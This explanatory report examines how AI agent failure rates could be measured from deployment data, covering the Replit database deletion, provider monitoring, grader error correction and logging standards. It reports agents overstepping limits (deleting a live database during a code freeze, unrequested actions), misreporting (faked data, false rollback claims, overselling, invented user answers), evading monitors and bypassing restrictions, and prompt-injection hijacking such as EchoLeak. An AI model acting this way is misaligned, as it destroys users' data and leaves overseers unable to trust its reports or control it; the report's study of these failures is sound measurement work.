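# What enterprise deployment data could reveal about real-world failures of AI agents

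## Agent failures and what a failure rate requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move records between systems. Some agents have deleted databases, published private files or sent money to the wrong place, and nobody yet knows how often this happens. Laboratory tests measure how agents behave on tasks that researchers design, so evidence about ordinary use has to come from enterprise deployment data: the logs of the companies that supply the models, the records of the organisations that run the agents, surveys, public lists of accidents and insurance claims. Calculating a failure rate from any of these sources requires deciding what counts as a failure and how to count the opportunities for one.

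An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's task, a description of the available tools and the text of everything that has happened so far, and it writes an action. Software outside the model carries out the action and returns the result as text. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished. Each action taken through a tool is called a tool call, and each run on a task is called a session. The provider is the company that supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical forms as coding agents that run shell commands, assistants that send and delete mail, browser agents that fill in web forms and wallet agents that sign transfers.

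An agent acts with the passwords, saved sign-ins and access rights of whoever started it, and those rights are usually far wider than the task needs. In one task from *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the agent only had to move an old database to a new layout. The task needed only an indirect reference to the live system's credentials, but all four combinations of agent and model leaked them. This is why Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of public disclosures, treat an agent failure as the failure of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and untrusted text.

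### Four kinds of failure

Misbehaviour is when an agent breaks a user's instruction or misreports what it did, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent might change files after the user has forbidden changes, or report that a test passed when it failed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them combine overreach with deception. METR counts such actions even if the user had set no rule against them, so the list is broader than misbehaviour as defined here.

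Hijacking means that an attacker redirects the agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads while working, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. If an agent goes wrong because an honest colleague left misleading notes in a project file, that is a different kind of failure, because there was no attacker.

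An agent exceeds its user's intent when it takes a step that the user neither asked for nor authorised, though no stated rule forbade it. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call such actions overeager. For example, a user makes a harmless request, and the agent also deletes unrelated files or rewrites a configuration that the user never mentioned. Their experiment ran the same scenarios on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without a passage in the prompt that stated what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. The wording of a request therefore affects whether a failure happens, as well as which class it would fall into.

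That leaves ordinary error, where an agent does what its user asked but misses a hazard, meaning some feature of its surroundings that makes harm possible. Claude Code removed the live systems of the online community DataTalks.Club with a command aimed at the wrong target. Another agent copied files out of a cloud folder and deleted the originals, without detecting that the files were empty placeholders. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents with real harm, and they describe the 62 that had no attacker as cases where an agent missed an ordinary hazard. That description is a little too simple, because they also labeled ten of the 72 as leaving the agent's scope and seven as breaking an explicit rule.

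Failures of any kind can also be sorted by outcome. In an incident, an agent's action harmed a real party. In a near miss, somebody caught the failure, or by luck it did no damage. A demonstrated vulnerability is a weakness that researchers showed an attacker could exploit, without a real victim. Kumar and colleagues use EchoLeak to illustrate the line between an incident and a demonstration. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything. The paper on EchoLeak called it a real-world exploit, but Kumar and colleagues classed it as a demonstration because they found no documented harm to any customer. Their catalogue contains few near misses. Of its 92 failures without an attacker, 87 did real harm and only five did not. The true share of failures that do harm is probably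 lower, with harmless ones seldom published.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

The best-known agent incident shows how much of this sorting depends on the evidence. Replit is a company whose agent builds and runs web applications from plain-language requests, which its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor, runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he began building an application for it with Replit's agent and posted about the work almost daily. The Register reported on his posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces that report.

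On 12 July Lemkin was delighted because he had a prototype within hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and did not mind. Then he began to complain that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and misstating the result of a unit test (an automatic check on a piece of code). The Register dates this complaint to 18 July, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates it to 17 July.

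On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the application's live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr later put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, after over a hundred hours of work. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied, according to Fortune (2025), that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when database queries came back empty. It also said that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, would not work. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked and that he had his data back.

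He carried on and tried another code freeze on 20 July, but the agent changed code within seconds. The same day Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to separate development and production databases automatically, improve rollback and add a planning mode in which the agent could not change the code.

The agent was working on a preview version of the application that shared a database with the live site. SaaStr admits that nobody on its side had imagined this. Any command that cleared the tables for development also cleared the live site's data.

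The case for calling the incident misbehaviour rather than ordinary error rests on the agent's breach of the freeze and its false statements. SaaStr reported eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but in The Register's report, Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings comes straight after a different offence, the agent's invention of a database of 4,000 fictional people. Masad attributed the false statement about the rollback to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents, TechTarget reported, which would make it ignorance. The Stack, however, pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide said plainly that a rollback covers database changes. A false report of what the agent had destroyed counts as misbehaviour either way, because misbehaviour does not require an intention to deceive.

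The argument that the deletion was an ordinary error depends on development and production sharing a database. If nothing the model could see showed that the development tables were also the live ones, the deletion was a familiar mistake that a human newcomer could have made. Wang and colleagues take this view when they recreate the event as a controlled experiment and remove the shared database as the cause. Yet in their list of root causes, they use a broken code freeze as the standard example of an agent disregarding instructions.

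The session log would settle most of this. It would show the exact command, whatever the model had read about the database, and whether the freeze was still in the text the model received at that moment. The last point matters because an agent can lose an instruction partway through a session. In another case that Wang and colleagues describe, an assistant condensed its long history to save space, lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without making them, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

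The agent's confession is a poor substitute for a log. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking it a leading question, whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions in which the model had caused some.

Secondary records introduce further distortions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has a machine-generated label, "lack of capability or robustness", but its summary emphasizes ignored instructions. The automatically generated text in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data.

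On the public evidence, the event belongs in both classes. Breaking the freeze and making false reports were misbehaviour, while destroying live records was ordinary error. Such overlap is common. Kumar and colleagues, who allow several labels per record, gave more than one to 350 of the 451 records that fell within their scheme. Labels can also change when incidents are relabelled. Wang and colleagues had the model that had settled disagreements in the first round of labelling relabel their 72 harmful incidents without seeing the final labels. Its answers matched those labels on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the root cause in only 55. A count of "misbehaviour" can therefore vary considerably with how incidents are labelled, even if no cases are missing.

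### From reports to a rate

Lemkin's case became public because he was watching, the damage was obvious, and he had an audience. Most failures will lack at least one of these. The relation between what happens and what the public hears is a simple product:

*reported failures = exposure × true failure rate × share detected × share reported*

Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which a failure could have occurred. The share detected is the fraction of failures that anyone notices, and the share reported is the fraction of noticed failures that reach whoever is counting.

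In a hypothetical example, agents run 10 million sessions in a year and one session in 20,000 fails, for a total of 500 failures. Deployers notice 40% of these failures, or 200, and publicly report 5% of the ones they notice, or 10. Dividing the 10 reported failures by 10 million sessions gives a rate of one failure per million sessions, which is fifty times lower than the true rate.

Now suppose that the agents are ten times worse and the companies ten times more discreet.

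| Invented figures | Better agents, more reporting | Worse agents, less reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| True failure rate | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Failures | 500 | 5,000 |
| Failures detected (40%) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of detected failures reported | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 10 | 10 |

The ten reports fit either column equally well. Likewise, if reports double from one year to the next, the agents may have become worse, but there may also have been twice as many sessions, or companies may have reported a larger share of their failures.

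Rough estimates of the detection and reporting rates still leave the true failure rate uncertain. Suppose an analyst is confident that deployers detect between 20% and 60% of failures and report between 1% and 10% of those they detect. Ten reports from 10 million sessions would then imply a true rate between 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 2,000 sessions, a thirtyfold range.

The two shares also vary with the kind of failure. An empty database is obvious, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months, and a false report from the agent makes its own detection less likely. Lemkin discovered that the agent was wrong about the rollback only because he tried it, and he told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged what the agent said. Public reports will therefore tend to over-represent failures that are obvious and quickly noticed, such as deletions.

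The equation also holds only if every report is true. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated and attributed the incident to human error. Aviation has had these problems for decades. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety, and Kumar and colleagues note that it warns that the reports cannot establish how often events happen or even a stable trend.

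### Units of exposure

So far the unit has been the session, but other sources will count tool calls, agents, companies or policy-years (one insurance policy in force for one year). The choice of unit changes the failure rate. In a hypothetical firm, 100 agents each handle 1,000 sessions a year, a session averages 20 tool calls, and five of the agents cause one incident each.

| Unit | Exposure in the year | Incidents per unit |
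|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 2,000,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Session | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Agent | 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Company | 1 | 5 (a survey would record "yes, at least one") |
| Policy-year | 1 | 5, but no claims if each loss fell below the deductible |

Every row is correct. A provider could truthfully advertise the first, while a survey of firms like this one could report that 100% of them had suffered an agent incident. Comparing the two figures requires knowing how many calls make up a session, how many sessions an agent handles and how many agents a company runs. The conversions also vary. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where a model takes one action per turn, the median session lasted between 3 and 12 turns depending on the model. If each action carried the same risk, the model with the longest sessions would look four times as dangerous per session as the one with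 the shortest.

Many sessions offer no chance of the failure in question. Suppose that only ten of the firm's agents could write to live data and that all five incidents came from those ten. Their rate is 1 in 2,000 sessions. The firm-wide rate of 1 in 20,000 is lower because it includes sessions from the other ninety agents, which could not have done the damage. The numerator also depends on what counts as one incident. Kumar and colleagues, for example, give a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had.

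### When nothing has gone wrong

Many deployers will be able to say they have had no failures. A clean record still puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent sessions without a failure.

If each session fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%; at any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely than that. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A record of 3,000 clean sessions is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, and ruling out rates above 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 clean sessions. The approximation is still decent for small samples. Wang and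 colleagues, using a slightly different formula, put the bound at about 20% after 15 harmless sessions and 11% after 30, where 3/*n* gives 20% and 10%.

The rule assumes that any failure would have been noticed. If deployers detect 40% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.4 × *n*), or 7.5/*n*. If the evidence is that no failures were publicly reported, and only 2% of failures become public, the bound rises to 150/*n*.

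It also assumes that sessions are independent, which is the weaker assumption for agents because sessions at one company share the same databases, permissions and habits. When Wang and colleagues ran five models through their rebuilt incidents, differences between incidents accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models for 2%. They also repeated some of the incidents thirty times with a single model. In one, a cleanup script reached into the user's home directory and caused damage in all 30 runs. In another, the agent could have deleted and recreated a cloud environment but did so in none of the 30. After the first few runs of an incident, further runs provided little information about other settings.

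A standard correction can estimate the size of the effect. If sessions come in groups of *m* and two sessions in the same group have correlation ρ, then *n* sessions carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten companies with 1,000 sessions each and no failures would seem to put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. With an invented but modest correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 sessions carry about as much information as 99 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3%.

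Conditions also change over time. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application gets its own production database, separate from the one used in development. A failure rate from before that change would overstate the risk of a repeat of Lemkin's accident, while a new model or permission can suddenly raise the rate.

### Four tests for a source

A source can support a failure rate only if it meets four requirements. Its definition of a failure must be clear enough that two people with the same log would count the same events, and the Replit case shows that this is not trivial. It must state its exposure in a unit that fits the failure. It needs an estimate of the chance that a failure was detected and then recorded, ideally from searching a sample of sessions for failures that the usual channels missed. Finally, its cases must represent the population that the rate is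 meant to describe. Lemkin was an investor working without a developer on one product over nine days, so his experience may be weak evidence about failures in a bank's engineering department.

Few sources will pass all four, but those that pass only some are still useful. A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen and often shows how. Dividing confirmed failures by a known exposure gives a minimum for the true failure rate in the group they came from, even when nobody knows how many other failures went unseen.

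## What model providers can see in their own traffic

Unless a company runs the model on its own machines, every step of its agent's loop passes through the model provider's servers, including the text sent to the model and the action it returns. A large provider therefore has records from thousands of companies and can measure exposure on a scale that no single deployer can, but counting failures in those records is much harder.

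### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an unusually detailed account of such records. It analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. This sample covers many kinds of agent but only single actions. The paper also analyses sessions of Claude Code, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish because the product is its own. These sessions cover only that product, which is mostly used for writing software.

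Claude labelled the sampled calls, using each call's instructions and conversation history. By its labels, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

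Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The Claude Code data shows how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. By default the product asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking every step to watching the agent and intervening when needed.

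### Why none of this is a failure rate

These percentages are useful measures of exposure and supervision, but they don't measure failures. The 0.8%, for instance, is about 8,000 sampled calls in which a mistake apparently could not have been undone. Calculating a failure rate for irreversible actions would require the number of mistakes among those 8,000 calls, and several features of API data make that number hard to determine.

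Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions. The assistant described earlier had been told not to delete emails itself, but by the time it deleted them, the text sent to the model no longer contained that instruction. Anyone who examined one of those delete calls, along with the history sent with it, would have seen an agent tidying a mailbox.

Sampling by call also gives long tasks more weight. A task that takes 200 calls is a hundred times as likely to appear in the sample as one that takes two. Anthropic warns that the sample reflects the volume of agent activity, not the mix of agents that companies run.

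The provider also cannot see what happens after a call. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were ever executed, and a person may later check the output of an agent that seems to run unsupervised. Labels for whether an action is reversible can be wrong for the same reason. The deletion of Lemkin's database at Replit would probably have looked irreversible, but he recovered the data. Because the live site used the same tables as the development database, a command aimed at the development database would have looked safer than it was.

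The labels contain errors. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds. Privacy constraints kept its researchers from reading more of the underlying data.

The group of calls with the highest average risk, 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, involved agents building hidden backdoors to steal API keys, but Anthropic believes that many such cases were security evaluations. Counting those as failures would overstate how often agents fail in real use. Anthropic's system also leaves out any group of calls that comes from too few customers, so an unusual accident at one company would not appear.

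### Interruptions as a stand-in for failures

A user who interrupts an agent may well have seen it do something wrong, so interruptions are a tempting substitute. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
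| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |
| Reasons outside the published groups | 32% |

Only the top two published reasons are likely to include many failures. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, missing context and corrections account for about 3% of their turns (32% of 9%), and adding slow or excessive runs brings the total to a little over 4%. But these groups mix clear failures, such as a wrong deletion that the user stops halfway, with events that may not be failures, such as a user pointing the agent to the right folder.

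Many failures also occur without an interruption. A user who has turned on automatic approval and stepped away will not interrupt the agent, and by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. If the agent falsely reports that its tests passed, the user has no reason to step in.

The interruption rate also depends on how people supervise. It nearly doubles as users gain experience, but it seems unlikely that Claude Code serves experienced users worse. They may watch more closely or attempt harder tasks. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions could reflect a better agent, more trusting users or both.

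Interruptions would be more useful for choosing which turns to review. Reviewers could read a random sample of interrupted turns and another of uninterrupted ones, and count the failures in each. From those counts, they could estimate the share of failures that users catch, one of the unknowns in the equation for reported failures.

### Detecting failures automatically

No provider can have people read millions of sessions, so the practical method is to have another model check the logs against a written definition of failure. The logs seem to be good enough evidence for this, because in the cases METR collected, no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, although five took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

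*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from outside the model providers, shows how the method works. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. It looked for overselling, in which an agent misrepresents how complete or well tested its work is, and for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens checks on its work without permission. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, read each session against a detailed rubric. For every case flagged as severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decided whether the flag should stand. The study found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

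In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview its user and record the answers as firm decisions for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back without an answer. The agent invented an answer to each one, saved them and presented them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, an agent wrote a new menu link and put the code live, then listed the link as "verified working" although it could not open the page the link was on. This counts as overselling under the rubric, where it is marked as a tough call.

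The researchers concentrated on removing false alarms from the severe cases. Because severe cases made up about 2% of sessions, a few remaining false alarms would have little effect. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, about one severe flag in eighteen would be false. For much rarer failures, the same error rate would make a far larger share of the flags false.

Suppose agents run 1 million sessions and 100 of them fail. A classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions.

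| Invented figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Did not fail | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 99.9% of the time, but only one flag in twelve is a real failure. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate eleven times too high.

If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the truth. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of all sessions flagged, *q*, is made up of real failures and false alarms:

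*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which medical statisticians use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, *q* is 0.00109, so *p* = (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.0001. This matches the example's true count of 100 failures in a million sessions.

The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the analyst believes the rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.10%, the formula gives 211 failures instead of 100. If the analyst believes it is 0.11%, the formula gives minus 11. Errors in *s* matter much less. Assuming that the classifier catches 80% of failures when it really catches 90% only raises the estimate to about 113.

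To pin the classifier's false-alarm rate down to between 0.09% and 0.11% with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to check it on nearly 400,000 sessions known to be harmless. Even then, the estimated number of failures could be anywhere from below zero to 211. If they knew the rate exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms would still move the estimate by about 70 failures in either direction. The rate will also differ between kinds of traffic. A classifier tuned on ordinary office work may raise many more false alarms at a company that tests security software.

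Having people read the flagged sessions is usually better. In the example, a careful review of all 1,090 would confirm 90 failures, which is a reliable minimum. The main uncertainty would then be how many failures the classifier missed among the nearly one million unflagged sessions. If reviewers read 10,000 of those and found no failures, there could still be up to about 300 missed ones by the rule of three. Providers can also stage failures and see how many the classifier catches, but this works only if the staged failures resemble real ones.

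### Rates that providers have published

OpenAI has published actual rates of unwanted behaviour, though mostly for chat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of a new model's behaviour with measurements taken after release. The post-release measurement for GPT-5.4 used about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each, with a separate prompt for each of 20 kinds of behaviour.

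The graders flagged 259 replies per 100,000, or about one in 390, for claiming to have completed a task or answered a question when the model had not. They flagged 207 per 100,000 for misstating what a tool had returned or inventing results. Both fit the earlier definition of misbehaviour. False claims to be working in the background were much rarer, at 8 per 100,000.

These rates have a clear definition and a known denominator, which makes them better than most evidence on agents. However, they are measured per reply. If replies failed independently, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 2.6% chance of containing at least one false claim of completed work. The rates also include harmless cases and don't measure how often users acted on a false statement.

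Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they did not correct the published rates for the graders' remaining errors. A grader cannot raise more false alarms than flags, so the published rates set an upper limit on false alarms. For claims of background work, that limit is about 8 in 100,000. A grader with so low a false-alarm rate would be excellent, but in principle all 8 flags could still be wrong.

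Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates, provided the graders make the same errors on both models. Misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. A constant false-alarm rate could not produce that increase, but a change in what people were asking might explain part of it. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next.

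This method cannot detect very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more evidence. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, so they could rule out only types more common than about one in 35,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions, such as an agent deleting a database, would fall below both limits.

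For studying enterprise agents, the larger limitation is that the ChatGPT data excludes business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excludes conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The remaining conversations are very different from the work of an agent with access to a company's payment system.

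OpenAI does have data on the agents its own staff use for work. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, the company monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and the more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It has caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. As of the post, OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

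SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reported that over five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest severity. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. Since "tens of millions" could mean 10 million to nearly 100 million, the alert rate was between about one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 sessions. The rate of genuine moderate failures that the monitor caught must be lower, because the alert rate includes the tests.

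OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic without more staged attacks and targeted tests. The monitor did flag everything that employees had reported on their own, but a reader of the researcher's post rightly objected that this was a low bar. Employees tend to notice obvious failures, which a monitor should also find easy, so a perfect score on those cases is weak evidence that it catches subtle ones.

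The published rates, with the outside study of coding sessions for comparison, differ in almost every respect:

| Source | Exposure | What the numerator counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | About 700,000 ChatGPT conversations, last reply only | Replies with false claims of completed work | 259 per 100,000 replies |
| Williams and colleagues | The same conversations | Replies with misstated or invented tool results | 207 per 100,000 replies |
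| SecurityBrief | Tens of millions of coding sessions inside OpenAI | Moderate alerts, including many from tests | About 1,000 |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat coding sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |

Each study used its own threshold for a serious case, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI's staff have far safer agents than the people in SWE-chat. In the SWE-chat study, inventing test results could count as severe even if nobody was harmed.

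Later publications show more clearly whether misaligned behaviour rose from one model to the next than how often it occurred. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with simulated tools, and found more misaligned behaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories. The *GPT-5.6 system card*, OpenAI's safety report for the next model, reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. Its opening summary adds only that "absolute rates remain low", so a deployer who runs a million sessions a year could not tell from it whether to expect ten cases or ten thousand.

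Anthropic has published another analysis of Claude Code, covering about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It describes how people use the agent, so it is mainly useful here for measuring exposure.

### What websites can see

Agents also leave traces at the services they visit. A shop or bank sees an agent log in, fill in a form and pay, whichever company made the model. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, published figures from its customers' sites for July to September 2026. It has a commercial interest in evidence that websites struggle to tell agents apart, because in June it launched a product that sorts agents into customers, authorised agents and adversaries (*Arkose Agent Trust Manager Helps Companies Accelerate Revenue*).

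Arkose covers logins, registrations, checkouts and similar steps. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) reports that roughly one in 5,200 of these sessions (about 0.02%) came from a named AI agent, and that by the end of September 65.2% of Arkose's customers had seen at least some. Counting by customer therefore makes agents look far more common than counting by session. Arkose publishes only shares and multiples, so outsiders can't work out how many sessions this was.

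Identifying agents is difficult. Only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions carried a verified signature under Web Bot Auth, a standard that lets a website confirm which product sent a request. Arkose instead infers which visitors are agents from their browsers and the timing of their actions. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Muse, a personal agent Meta launched on 8 September, looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. Other visitors can also be mistaken for agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 414,210 visits to one marketplace in which attackers testing stolen passwords posed as AI agents. Because agents are rare, a detector that mistook 0.02% of other sessions for agents would double the number of agent sessions counted.

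Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. "Legitimate" means that the session was not abusive, so an agent that buys the wrong flight for a real customer would still count as legitimate. The remaining 22.6% is therefore not a failure rate. Arkose treats named products as agents and all other automation as bots, so a criminal's home-made agent counts as a bot. Its chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that this accounts for "a meaningful part" of the gap between agents and bots.

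Arkose also judged 70.5% of registration sessions to be attempts to create fake accounts. That figure covers all traffic, human and automated, and Gosschalk said it does not measure fraud caused by agents.

An agent's technical profile can also be a poor guide to what it does. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions by Instinct, another personal agent, as medium or high risk, because Instinct keeps changing the technical details that sites use to recognise a device, as attackers do. The share for Muse was 24.9%. Arkose linked no session of either agent to an attack. Meta is an Arkose customer, so independent confirmation of the Muse result would be useful.

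Websites and model providers could each fill in much of what the other lacks. A shop knows whether the customer later returned the goods or disputed the payment, but not what the customer asked the agent to buy. The provider has the request but often doesn't know how the purchase turned out. Linking the two records would make it possible to count wrong purchases, including those that went through without a technical error. Linking them may become harder, because Meta plans to encrypt Muse's conversations so that even Meta cannot read a user's instructions.

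## What organisations running agents record and say in surveys

A company that runs an agent in its own business can record what the agent was asked to do, whose account it used, who approved the step and whether somebody later had to undo it. Very little of this reaches the public. Outsiders mostly get surveys in which managers say whether their company has had an incident.

### What a deployer can log

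Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund and an agent handles the request. The shop could keep a record of seven things:

| Step | What the log could hold |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message and the shop's standing instructions to the agent |
| Material read | The order history, the refund policy and any attachments |
| Tool call | The command to the payment system, with the amount and account |
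| Permission used | The login under which the payment system accepted the command |
| Approval | The employee who confirmed the refund, and what that employee saw |
| Result | The payment system's reply |
| Later correction | A reversal, complaint or disputed payment in the following weeks |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs that an agent exchanges with users or tools. Such a log covers the request, the material, the tool call and the result. The other three items are often stored elsewhere, for example in the login system, a ticket queue or the accounts department, and somebody has to link them.

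Permission records are a known weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that more than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, and 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems. For example, if an agent issues refunds under an employee's login, the payment record will name the employee.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software records about how it runs, has been drafting a format for AI agents. The format's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires software that runs an agent to record the type of operation and the model provider. The software must also record the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier when these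 are available. Token counts, which measure how much text the model processed, are recommended. The instructions, messages and list of available tools are optional and are recorded only if the deployer turns them on. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data.

The conversation identifier lets a deployer join separate calls into sessions, which Anthropic could not reliably do with its API traffic. The error field covers events such as timeouts and server faults, but if an agent deletes the wrong table and the database runs the command successfully, no error is recorded. An error rate calculated from these spans would therefore mostly measure crashes.

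The agent conventions have no field for who approved an action, which permission it used or whether anybody later reversed it. Deployers who want to record these have to add their own fields, and each will probably do it differently. The common fields also keep changing, so two companies could both follow the standard and still produce logs that don't match. The database company Greptime (2026) found the conventions still marked as in development in May 2026, with changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One of those releases renamed the field for the provider. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project has since moved the AI fields to a separate repository.

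### Telling the four kinds of failure apart

An OpenTelemetry record without the optional message content could look the same for four different kinds of failure. For example, it might show that an agent successfully deleted a client folder. This would be misbehaviour if the user had told the agent to delete nothing, and hijacking if the agent was following a hidden instruction in a supplier's document. It would be exceeding intent if the user had asked the agent only to sort invoices and it cleared the folder to tidy up. It would be an ordinary error if the user had asked the agent to delete old accounts and one of them was still active.

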